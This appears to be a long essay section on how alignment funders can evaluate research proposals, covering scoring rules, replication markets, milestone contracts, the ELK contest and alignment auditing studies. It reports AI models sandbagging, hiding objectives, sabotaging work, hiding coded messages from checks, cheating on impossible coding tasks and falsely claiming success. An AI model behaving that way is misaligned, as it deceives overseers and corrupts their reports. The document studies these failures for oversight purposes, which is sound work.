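Proposers and reviewers can also state probabilities and earn rewards for accuracy. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a proposer privately believes her lie detector has a 30% chance of passing an agreed test. If she says 30%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she says 80%, it is 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.46. The extra penalty is always the square of the gap between her stated and private probabilities, here 0.5² = 0.25, so she minimises her expected penalty by saying what she believes.

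That is true only if the penalty is all she cares about. Say the grant is worth £200,000 to her, and every ten points she adds to the forecast raise her chance of winning it by two points. Moving from 30% to 80% is then worth £20,000. If the funder fines her £10,000 times her Brier score, the exaggeration costs her only £2,500 on average. The funder could set the fine at £80,000 times the score, which would exactly cancel the gain from saying 80%, but she would still profit from a smaller exaggeration and would do best to say 55%. To bring her best answer down to 35%, the funder would need to multiply the score by £400,000, twice the value of the grant. (I have generously let the funder fine her whether or not she wins, although an unfunded detector may never face the test.)

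*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes this conflict between scoring rules and the stakes of a decision. Earlier research had established the conflict for markets and competitions. The conflict is a good reason to score reviewers, who don't receive the grant, and to treat proposers' own forecasts mainly as a record for later.

Reviewers have a different reason to misreport when their forecasts decide which proposal the funder tries. Suppose a reviewer gives proposal A a 50% chance of success and proposal B a 5% chance. If he reports this honestly, the funder tries A, and his expected penalty is 0.25. If he says 4% for A and 5% for B, the funder tries B, the worse proposal, and his expected penalty is less than 0.05. He isn't penalized for lying about A because nobody finds out how A would have done.

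Theorists' remedy is to give every proposal a known chance of being tried and to weight each score by the inverse of that chance. If the funder has a one-in-twenty chance of trying B, B's score counts twenty times when B is tried. Each forecast then matters equally on average, whichever proposal the reviewer favours. The partial lottery described earlier would supply those chances for proposals in the middle of the ranking. But a reviewer's pay would depend heavily on a few unlikely draws. A laboratory also can't use this remedy to decide whether to rely on a system, since it would sometimes have to deploy one that it believed to be unsafe.

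Peer prediction methods pay reviewers according to how their answers relate to other reviewers' answers, so they don't require outcomes. Under the right assumptions, honesty is the best strategy, so these methods can reveal what reviewers sincerely believe. But if all the reviewers share a blind spot, they can all be paid for honest answers that are wrong.

### Betting on replications

The best evidence that forecasts can help judge research comes from markets on whether published findings replicate. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) let researchers trade contracts that paid out if another team replicated a psychology finding. The price of a contract was the market's estimate of the probability that the finding would replicate. Counting a price above 50% as a prediction of success, the market was right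 about 71% of the 41 completed replications, while the traders' own forecasts in an earlier survey were right about 58%.

The traders were too optimistic. The average final price was about 55%, but only 16 of the 41 findings (39%) replicated. Someone who predicted failure every time would have been right in 61% of cases, ten percentage points below the market's accuracy.

Later results weakened the case for using prediction markets instead of surveys. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects that forecast whether 103 published findings would replicate. Markets were right in 73% of cases and surveys in 71%. A funder can therefore get most of the benefit by averaging private forecasts, without running a market.

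These forecasters could be scored because the replications had clear results and somebody had already paid for them. Alignment funders could create similar conditions for the parts of a proposal that can be clearly tested. Before a rerun, they could ask twenty researchers whether a lie detector's balanced accuracy will stay above 0.7 on models that an independent team has trained to lie. But a market on whether the detector would catch a superintelligent system's lies might never pay out, and a bad enough failure could kill everyone, including the traders who had predicted it. Its price would therefore reflect what traders expected other traders to think.

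### Contracts that make failure affordable

Some funders already pay in stages. UK AISI pays its grants monthly in arrears, subject to reports based on milestones, and considers advance payment only in exceptional cases. This protects the funder against a team that does no work, but it protects less against overstatement, because a team can meet a milestone such as "release the detector" even if the detector works poorly.

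A better first milestone is the test that the proposers said could count against their proposal. Suppose a fund supports 20 projects at £300,000 each, and each can run that test for £50,000 of its grant. If half the projects fail and stop there, the fund saves £2.5 million of its £6 million to spend on other ideas. Each team should earn its first payment by running the test as agreed and publishing the result, whatever it is.

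The second payment creates a new problem, since a team that will lose £250,000 if the test fails has a strong reason to find fault with the test. One solution is to have outsiders run it. Another is to let the money follow the researcher. If a researcher stops a project eight months into a two-year grant because the method failed, she could keep her salary for the other sixteen months and work on something else. Reporting the failure would then cost her the idea but not her income. (Staff who object to a laboratory's plans need a similar kind of job security.)

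Portable money weakens the incentive to propose ideas that are likely to last, and someone could collect several years' salary by ending one hopeless project after another. A funder could limit this by offering portable money only to people who passed the original review, requiring a full account of what failed, and quickly reviewing the new idea before transferring the money. Some abuse would probably still waste less than having able people defend failed methods until their grants run out.

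Rewarding people for publishing failures addresses the same problem. Some journals now accept a study on the basis of its plan, before anyone knows the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared such papers in psychology with ordinary ones. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of those accepted in advance. Researchers may choose this format for ideas they doubt, which would explain part of the gap, but the gap is so large that ordinary publication very likely hides many failures. An alignment funder could promise publication and a modest bonus for any registered experiment. The bonus would be the same for success and failure, because paying more for failure would encourage people to run experiments badly.

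Bounties reward outsiders for finding flaws. They suit mistakes that everyone can recognise once somebody points them out, like the wrongly set threshold in the lie detector's code. But if a thorough check takes two weeks and has a one in ten chance of finding anything, a £5,000 bounty is worth £500 on average, and few qualified people will work for that. An unclaimed bounty may therefore mean only that nobody looked. If the funder instead pays a fee for the search and a bonus for each confirmed flaw, it will have a record of who looked and for how long.

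It is harder to award a bounty for finding a flaw in an argument about future systems, because the proposer will dispute that it is a flaw. Somebody has to settle the dispute, so the bounty depends on the same uncertain judgement it was supposed to improve.

### Mechanism design for AI systems

Some economists are applying these tools to AI systems themselves. One of the Alignment Project's 60 grants went to Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues for work on mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules that give self-interested parties a reason to behave well. According to UK AISI, they will also study systems built to remember or deliberately forget, which could allow incentives impossible with people.

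*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary paper from the project, studies an AI agent whose aims and abilities are both unknown. As in Milgrom's model, the agent can conceal information but can't fake it, so it can deliberately do badly on a test but can't pass one that is beyond it. A developer tests the agent and then decides how much freedom to give it.

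Whether testing helps depends on whether abler agents are more or less biased. If they are less biased, the developer wants to give them more freedom. Abler agents then have no reason to hide their ability, and weaker agents can't fake it, so the developer does as well as if it knew everything. If abler agents are more biased, the developer wants to restrict them more tightly, so they would pretend to be weak. Testing is then pointless, because the developer can do no better than set one limit for all agents.

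The paper is about AI agents, but human proposers may pose a similar problem. A demanding test is a good way to identify trustworthy teams if the more competent teams are also more candid. But a funder who trusts teams because of their impressive results will trust the wrong people if the teams best able to produce such results are also the most inclined to overstate them.

Another of the paper's examples resembles the problem of a biased reviewer. A weak monitor can see how biased a stronger AI is, but the monitor is also biased. The developer lets the monitor choose the stronger AI's rewards from a menu. If the monitor misreports the stronger AI's bias, the chosen rewards will sometimes tempt that AI into an extreme action that the monitor strongly prefers to avoid. The monitor therefore reports truthfully, and the developer needs to know only the largest bias the monitor might have. But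 the scheme works by leaving a harmful action available and attractive after a false report, so an honest mistake by the monitor could also lead the stronger AI to take that action.

Bergemann and colleagues also show that a developer can achieve almost anything by scoring several agents on their reports about each other, provided that the agents hold sufficiently distinct beliefs. This result assumes that rewards are free and unlimited, which may be reasonable when they are numbers in a training process but not when they come from a funder with £27 million. The framework also assumes that the developer knows every possible action, though not which ones an agent can perform. UK AISI has asked researchers how well safety mechanisms work when a system has unanticipated capabilities, a question that Bergemann and colleagues leave to future work.

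### Experts who believe their own claims

Nearly all of these devices assume that experts know the truth and need a reason to tell it. A self-deceived proposer doesn't know it. If she sincerely believes that her detector has an 80% chance of passing a test when the real chance is 30%, she will expect her best Brier score from reporting 80%. She will also enter Milgrom's market in good faith and willingly accept a contract that pays her only for success.

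Larger rewards for accuracy may not change a researcher's mind. Making the prize for accuracy ten times larger didn't remove the debaters' bias in Schwardmann and colleagues' study. Even the larger prize was small compared with what is at stake in a career, but a researcher's career usually rewards her for believing in her method, so those higher stakes could make the bias worse.

Checks don't have this weakness, because they reveal a false claim whether or not the proposer believed it. Opposed advocates can also help, since the critic doesn't share the proposer's hopes. Portable funding may help a little, because people notice more easily that an idea has failed when their salary doesn't depend on it.

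Forecasts from self-deceived experts are still worth collecting if the funder uses them to learn how much to discount each expert's confidence. Suppose a proposer assigns 80% probability to each of ten predictions, and only four come true. If she were well calibrated and the predictions were independent, a result that bad would occur less than 1% of the time. The funder can then treat her 80% as closer to 40%, without deciding whether she is dishonest or overoptimistic.

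Ten predictions about experiments due within a year could produce such a record before the grant ends. They might concern whether a result will replicate, how far accuracy will fall on a new model, or whether the team will finish on time. The funder could then apply the same discount to her claim that the method will work on much more capable systems, but this assumes that she is no more overconfident about those systems than about next year's experiments. She may well be more overconfident about them, since she can learn from the results of next year's experiments.

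## Trying to break the proposals on the shortlist

Reviewers and forecasters mostly judge a description of a proposal. Once the shortlist is small enough, a funder can also pay people to try to make each proposal fail, which researchers call adversarial testing or red-teaming. The funder and proposer first agree on what the proposal claims and what counts as a pass. People who gain by finding a flaw then run the test on cases the proposer has never seen. Other testers repeat the test elsewhere, and the funder publishes the result even if the proposal fails.

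### A test that the lie detector could fail

The lie detector's proposers have said that a balanced accuracy below 0.7 on models trained to lie would count against it. That criterion is too vague to be the pass mark, because a detector that catches 41% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers scores 0.7, and so does one that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 55% of honest answers. The agreement should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of error. It should also specify who picks the models and forbid changing the detector's threshold after seeing the answers.

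The test also has to be large enough. Suppose the agreed limit on false alarms is 1%. To be 95% confident that a detector meets the limit, a tester has to run it on about 300 honest answers without a single false alarm. Those answers should come from many models, because answers from one model may all reflect the same habit. If the detector passes on five models picked at random from a large pool, the tester can be 95% confident only that it would fail on less than 45% of the pool.

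Journals accept registered reports before the results are known. Scheel and colleagues found that 44% of these papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers, which suggests that it matters to set the plan in advance. Registration stops a team from redefining success afterwards but not from choosing an easy test, so critics should help write the plan.

The critics would probably start with known weaknesses. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detection methods that work on one type of lie often fail on another, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive. So the critics should train some models to lie in unfamiliar ways and some honest models to sound suspicious.

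Critics need rules too, because a lie detector's failure on a model that is merely confused proves little. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for which UK AISI set such rules. A red team trained some models to "sandbag", or hide what they can do. Each of these had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task when given a secret password, which proved that it had the ability. The honest models could score no more than five points below the models they came from. Critics of the lie detector could use a password in the same way. A model that answers correctly with it and falsely without it has evidently stored the right answer, although its false answer may still be a reflex and not a lie.

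Someone should also check that each planted flaw is really there. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, before testing a method on models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours. They used preregistered criteria to filter the models by how clearly each one showed its behaviour, and tested seven. Without that check, a method could have scored lower for failing to find flaws that were barely present.

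The proposers mustn't see the test cases, because even an honest team will tune its method to cases it knows. Outsiders can keep the models and report one final score. They also need new cases for every attempt. If a worthless detector has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a team that tries five times has a 23% chance of passing at least once.

Repeating a test on a different model can change the result completely. Anthropic's researchers had found two ways to get a model to reveal a hidden objective. Having it write the user's next message revealed relevant information in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a description of an AI assistant did so in 11.4%. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried both on a different model that they had trained to hide the same kind of objective, and the rates fell to nearly zero. They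 also used a different training method, so the replication doesn't show whether the model or the training made the difference. Because the older probe's accuracy varied so much between models, an outside team should repeat the lie detector test on models chosen at random.

Alignment researchers seldom arrange such checks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight duties for the field, including registering hypotheses in advance, reporting failures, and commissioning at least one "hostile replication" of any major safety claim. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

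Navaie's study also shows why registration is useful. The registered plan calls for at least 30 papers, each classified by two people. Navaie classified the ten pilot papers alone, and because the plan is public, any reader can see how far the pilot falls short of it.

### Answering proposals with counterexamples

Critics can't run a proposal that exists only on paper, but they can describe a situation in which it would fail. Christiano's Alignment Research Center organised a contest that used this approach in early 2022.

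The contest was about "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to answer truthfully when it has the information to do so. In the standard example, a camera watches a diamond. An AI system has a predictor, which forecasts what the camera will show, and a reporter, which answers questions about the room. People can reward the reporter only for answers that look right to them. An honest reporter, which describes the room, will therefore do no better in training than one that describes what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a fake picture, only the honest reporter will say that the diamond is gone. Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the honest reporter.

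Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed in advance the counterexamples the center already knew. The center offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived them all, so that only a new counterexample could break it, and up to $50,000 for especially promising ideas. If the center posted a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to survive that one as well.

The Alignment Research Center's ELK prize received 197 proposals. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, 32 of them (16%) won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and another 24 received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each. The total came to $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal. The center grouped about 90% of the entries into families and gave a counterexample for each family, including those that won, so winning a prize didn't mean that the method worked.

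In one exchange, some entrants noticed that the dishonest reporter gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or the picture is fake, so they suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The center answered that a reporter could earn this reward by varying its answers at random. Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that were useful to a second AI system, since random answers wouldn't be. But the reporter could then pass information to that system by hiding a code in its choice of words. Entrants responded by stripping out the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. The center replied that the reporter could still hide a code in its answers about things nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. The center considered this a substantial new assumption, so it gave prizes to the proposals that had forced it to make it.

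These counterexamples only had to be conceivable. The center admitted that it wasn't clear whether one of them was computationally feasible. A method that lost in this contest might therefore work on every system anyone builds. A laboratory deciding whether to rely on a method should still want to know about a conceivable failure, but a funder shouldn't reject a research project for that reason alone. The center warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

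The center was also both critic and judge, and it acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. One entrant later disputed that the published counterexample applied to their proposal. Still, the contest gave later researchers a public list of ways such methods can fail, much like the list of attacks that preceded AES.

The center had already considered most of the approaches that entrants suggested. There may have been few good ideas missing. The center's long description of the problem may also have led everyone to think about it in the same way, in which case more entries of the same kind would have added little.

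### Hiding a flaw for auditors to find

Auditors look for dangerous behaviour in existing models, and a funder can test their methods by planting a flaw and seeing whether they find it. Anthropic ran the best-known such test in March 2025 and reported it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It trained a model to exploit the quirks of reward models, the automated graders that stand in for human raters during training. The model learned from invented documents that these graders gave higher scores to, for example, recipes with chocolate and answers that ended with film recommendations. Further training taught it to conceal that it was trying to raise its scores.

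Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth could question the model but couldn't examine its training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, observes that success relied heavily on samples of that data. A regulator who can only question a finished model has the same kind of access as the team that failed.

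The winning teams had an advantage that real auditors may lack. Marks (2025) points out in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that some of the training documents more or less stated what the model was doing, so an auditor who found one would understand most of its behavior. Marks, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the test, estimates that building the model took eight to twelve months of full-time work by one person. Human auditors can be tested on it only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

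AI auditors can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers had used the audited model to develop the agent, so it might succeed less often on an unfamiliar flaw.

Unlike these auditors, UK AISI's had to tell flawed models from sound ones. They received five models, two of which were sandbagging. The red team had given some of the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. To win, the auditors had to put at least 90% probability on sandbagging for each sandbagging model and no more than 50% for each honest one. They also had to present evidence that a referee found clear enough. After 160 hours of work between them, they had classified one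 model correctly. They had accused all three honest models of sandbagging and missed one of the two that were.

Probes designed to detect deception gave the auditors some help, correctly pointing to one of the sandbagging models. But the odd habits also set off false alarms, and the auditors couldn't tell which readings to trust. This counts against the lie detector, because a test on ordinary honest answers would miss this kind of failure.

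In a further 80 hours, the auditors could also train the models, and they got two of the five right, which is still worse than guessing. Training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so it didn't reliably show which ones were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. They caution that their artificial sandbaggers may be easier to fix than real ones.

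Anthropic's auditing did much better when the flawed models made no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to reach a verdict. He classified all five models correctly, which would happen by chance once in 32 tries if he had tossed a coin for each. The agent's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, but the agent obscured it by averaging over thousands of transcripts.

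### Whether to give auditing methods a score

Marks argues that researchers should use tests like these to measure progress. Without the standard scores that guide work on capabilities, alignment researchers struggle to tell whether a project is going well, and a few prominent people decide what is worth working on. For auditing, Marks proposes that a new tool be considered useful if giving it to an AI auditor raises the auditor's success rate on a standard set of flawed models. This criterion would also make it harder for proposers to choose tests that suit their own tools.

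*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58%. A tool that altered the model's activations to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. It often made the model confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

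The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed each behaviour. The average success rate was 51.3% on models trained with the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% on those trained with the hardest. On the hardest models, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than it did by chatting alone. A proposer who tested a tool only on the easy models could honestly report a large improvement. The scoring was also generous, since the agent could name ten possible behaviours and needed only one to be right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark couldn't measure how often an auditor would accuse a sound model, which is the mistake that made UK AISI's team lose.

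In the discussion of Marks's essay, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray. He argued that nobody can predict which problems a major scientific advance will solve, and that physics would have lost most of its later progress if physicists after Galileo had only tried to improve some agreed number. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment, and fears they will instead optimise somebody else's poor proxy. Marks agreed about bad metrics, but replied that Ngo hadn't shown this one was bad. He also thought that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove an insight is real.

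In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that current models are bad at keeping secrets, so a method can do well by provoking them until they slip up. He doesn't expect that to work on the systems that worry him most. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, thought methods would usually score close to 0% or 100% on any given model, so the hard and valuable part is building good models to test them on.

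Later work gives Ngo's objection some support. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied Petri, a widely used tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents situations to tempt another, the target, into bad behaviour, and AI judges grade the result from 1 to 10. The study measured how far targets cheated on impossible coding tasks. With one pairing of models, letting the auditor consult a real codebase cut the average cheating score from 4.8 to 1.3. With another, giving the auditor records of the target's performance on a related benchmark raised it from 1.7 to 6.1. Much of that increase appeared even when the auditor received only a summary of what the benchmark tested. The targets hadn't changed, so a developer could make a model look much better or worse by choosing what to show the auditor.

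Scores are still useful if funders give bad ones more weight than good ones. If a tool can't find crude, planted flaws in today's models, there is little reason to expect it to find subtle ones later. Success on crude flaws is much weaker evidence that the tool will work on a system that conceals its aims well. Funders should also require separate results for each way of planting a flaw, and settle the auditor's set-up before anyone sees a score.

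The test models would be more convincing if some had flaws that nobody had planted. Kane and colleagues looked for such flaws with a method that trains a small fraction of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour. A model that already has the tendency should learn it faster. An earlier, large-scale search had found prompts that made one of Alibaba's Qwen models claim to have run code that it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When the team trained 5% of the parameters, the model showed the false claims at 64% of the level that full training produced, and the other two behaviours at 0%. But an auditor still has to guess which behaviour to look for, and the team hasn't compared its method with others in a realistic audit.

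### What codebreakers can demonstrate

Cryptographers have run adversarial tests on a much larger scale. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited them to submit encryption and signature methods that could withstand quantum computers. It received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete. Cryptographers could then publicly attack each other's designs, and a successful attack could build the attacker's reputation. By 2020 NIST had narrowed the field to seven finalists and eight alternates.

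Even then, two prominent candidates failed. Rainbow, a signature method based on a design from 2005, was a finalist. In February 2022 Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, and the title is accurate for Rainbow's lowest security level. That July, NIST advanced SIKE, an encryption method based on an idea from 2011, to another round. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to recover a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack used a 1997 theorem from a branch of mathematics that few cryptographers knew well.

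SIKE survived a decade of attacks by people who mostly had the same tools, before someone with different knowledge broke it. More scrutiny of the same kind would have added little, as with the repeated reviews of 800 proposals. A funder testing the lie detector should therefore include critics from outside its field, such as psychologists who study deception or people who break security software for a living.

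NIST also prepared for the possibility that the methods it chose had hidden flaws. Three of the four it selected in July 2022 rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The fourth relies on quite different mathematics, and the backup encryption method NIST picked in 2025 doesn't use lattices either.

That caution looked wise in November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on results that one of its AI models had found in lattice cryptography. Three of them support the security of some lattice systems, but the other describes a new attack. It would let a quantum computer solve certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly with problem size than exponential time does. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's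 Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main lattice standards that came out of the contest. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised continuing the move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

Alignment researchers can copy much of this, including the public attacks, the years of waiting and the backups that depend on different assumptions, but not the way cryptographers settle disputes. Anyone who doubted Beullens could run his program and watch it recover a key. If a critic says that the lie detector will fail on a much more capable model, nobody can run that model to check. The proposer can call the objection speculation, and the critic can't prove that the objection is right.

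NIST's contest was also about future machines, since no quantum computer could yet break ordinary encryption. But physicists have a precise theory of what a quantum computer can do, so cryptographers can analyse an attack before anyone builds a machine that can run it. We have no comparable theory of what a future AI system could do to evade a lie detector.

A cipher also stays the same while people attack it, so each year it goes unbroken is more evidence that it is secure, but a lie detector must be refitted to each new model. Its success on last year's models is evidence about next year's only if the new ones represent lying in much the same way, which is one of the assumptions its critics are trying to test.

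Adam Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, has suggested a way to study some of these future failures now. *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025) proposes testing the whole process for training a model. Researchers would run that process in many simulated worlds, each with its own training data and definition of failure. A failure could even be the AI killing everyone, since the people in the simulation aren't real.

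If the process never failed in about 60 simulated worlds drawn at random, the researchers could be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 5% of such worlds. They would need about 3,000 worlds without a failure to lower that limit to 0.1%, and would have to train a model from scratch in each. The guarantee extends to the real world only if the real world could plausibly have been one of the draws. Critics could attack that assumption by looking for something important about reality that all the simulations leave out.

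## Judging research produced by AI systems

AI models increasingly write the proposals, and they can do so much faster than people can read them. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that proposed 1,601 ways to correct faults in language models. Baig and colleagues gave their researchers about six minutes per proposal, and at that speed one person would need about 160 hours to read all 1,601. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers in the same study earned $150 an hour.

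Although a model has no salary or reputation to protect, it can overstate its findings because its developers train it partly by rewarding work that people approve of. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

### Errors that training leaves behind

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan much like the one Leike proposed in 2022. AI agents first write code and run experiments for human alignment researchers. They then help to build the safety case for the next generation of agents, which takes over more of the research, and so on. In the later stages people mostly judge finished work and allocate resources, as a grant-making body does. The paper argues that this could end with a laboratory confidently deploying a dangerous system, even if the agents have no hidden aims. (A model that deliberately sabotaged the research would be a separate danger.)

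The argument starts from tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. People do many other fuzzy tasks reliably, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, even though nobody can write down exact rules for them. Judging what the evidence implies about a theory is harder. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible "aether", and physicists gave the idea up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could correct their mistakes because they eventually found contrary evidence. A laboratory that makes such a mistake about a powerful AI system may find out only when the system does serious harm.

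Training on human approval makes these mistakes harder to find. Suppose a model's first 100 papers contain 100 errors, and reviewers notice 60 of them. If training then removes nine tenths of the errors that reviewers would notice, the next 100 papers contain 6 noticeable errors and 40 that reviewers miss. The work looks ten times as reliable, but the total number of errors has fallen only from 100 to 46. More training could even increase the number that reviewers miss, because a mistake that makes a paper more convincing earns approval. Human researchers want approval too, but Bowkis and colleagues think that training pushes an AI model's work towards it more strongly.

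AI systems may also make different errors from the ones reviewers have learned to expect. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested may see the name and behave well because of it. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it. Models can also work out who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise a test from wording that no human would think to check.

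The volume of AI-produced research puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly. Agents may also invent the measures of success that other agents optimize for, and a flaw in one measure would affect every result that depends on it. Eventually an agent might justify a method with concepts people can't follow. Evaluators would then have to rely on what Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation, which uses evidence such as the agent's record on questions people can check.

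Bowkis and colleagues argue that all this could happen, but they don't measure how many errors survive review. In one experiment they suggest, a red team would get an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. This would show how well reviewers catch planted errors, but their argument is mainly about errors that nobody planted.

### Claiming to have finished

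Some overstatement by current models is easy to measure. Testers can give a model an impossible coding task and know that any claim of success is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests of this kind in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29%.

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. OpenAI published it in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Two earlier models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, lied in 7% and 10% of attempts, so the newer and more capable model lied more often. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour.

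Several other models have done better. *Section 4a*, notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.6. Telling the models not to cheat lowered these rates to 20% and 37.5% respectively. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog's summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card, reports that 4.6% of that model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than the company's previous models to falsely claim it had finished a task.

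OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved far more than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In about one in 400 real coding tasks taken from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did things a reasonable user would strongly object to, and OpenAI's examples included making up research results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) then reported a large improvement. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a search tool was broken, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions it normally gives its models to prevent such deception.

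A funder can't work out from the ratios alone how many of Astra's reports to doubt, since a fourfold drop could be from 80% to 20% or from 4% to 1%. The absolute rates depend heavily on the task. The rate of one in 400 is for ordinary work, most of which a model can do, while the 29% rate is for a task that nobody can do. Alignment research probably contains more problems of the second kind than ordinary programming does.

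Even a low rate of false claims matters when real successes are rare. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at a hard problem and 20 succeed. If the agents falsely claim success in only 5% of the other 980, the funder receives 49 false claims and 20 true ones, so about 71% of the reported successes are false. At GPT-5.5's rate of 29%, the share would be 93%. A rerun would expose most false claims about code, but it could miss a false claim about how a method will work on future systems.

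### Ten faults and a scoreboard

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI agents a kind of alignment research that is easier to score. They chose ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, so they could judge whether a method worked by its test results rather than a reviewer's opinion.

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small open model. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results. AI monitors checked that the code matched the paper, and that the method did not use benchmark questions or learn from a stronger model's answers. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the model, and a separate program scored the retrained model. All five could see the scores and build on each other's work.

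This procedure includes several precautions that are hard to get from human proposers. The paper served as a registered plan, and comparing it with the code might have caught the lie detector's wrongly set threshold. The agents never saw the test questions.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. An agent therefore had to improve every benchmark to score well. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

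| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
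| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

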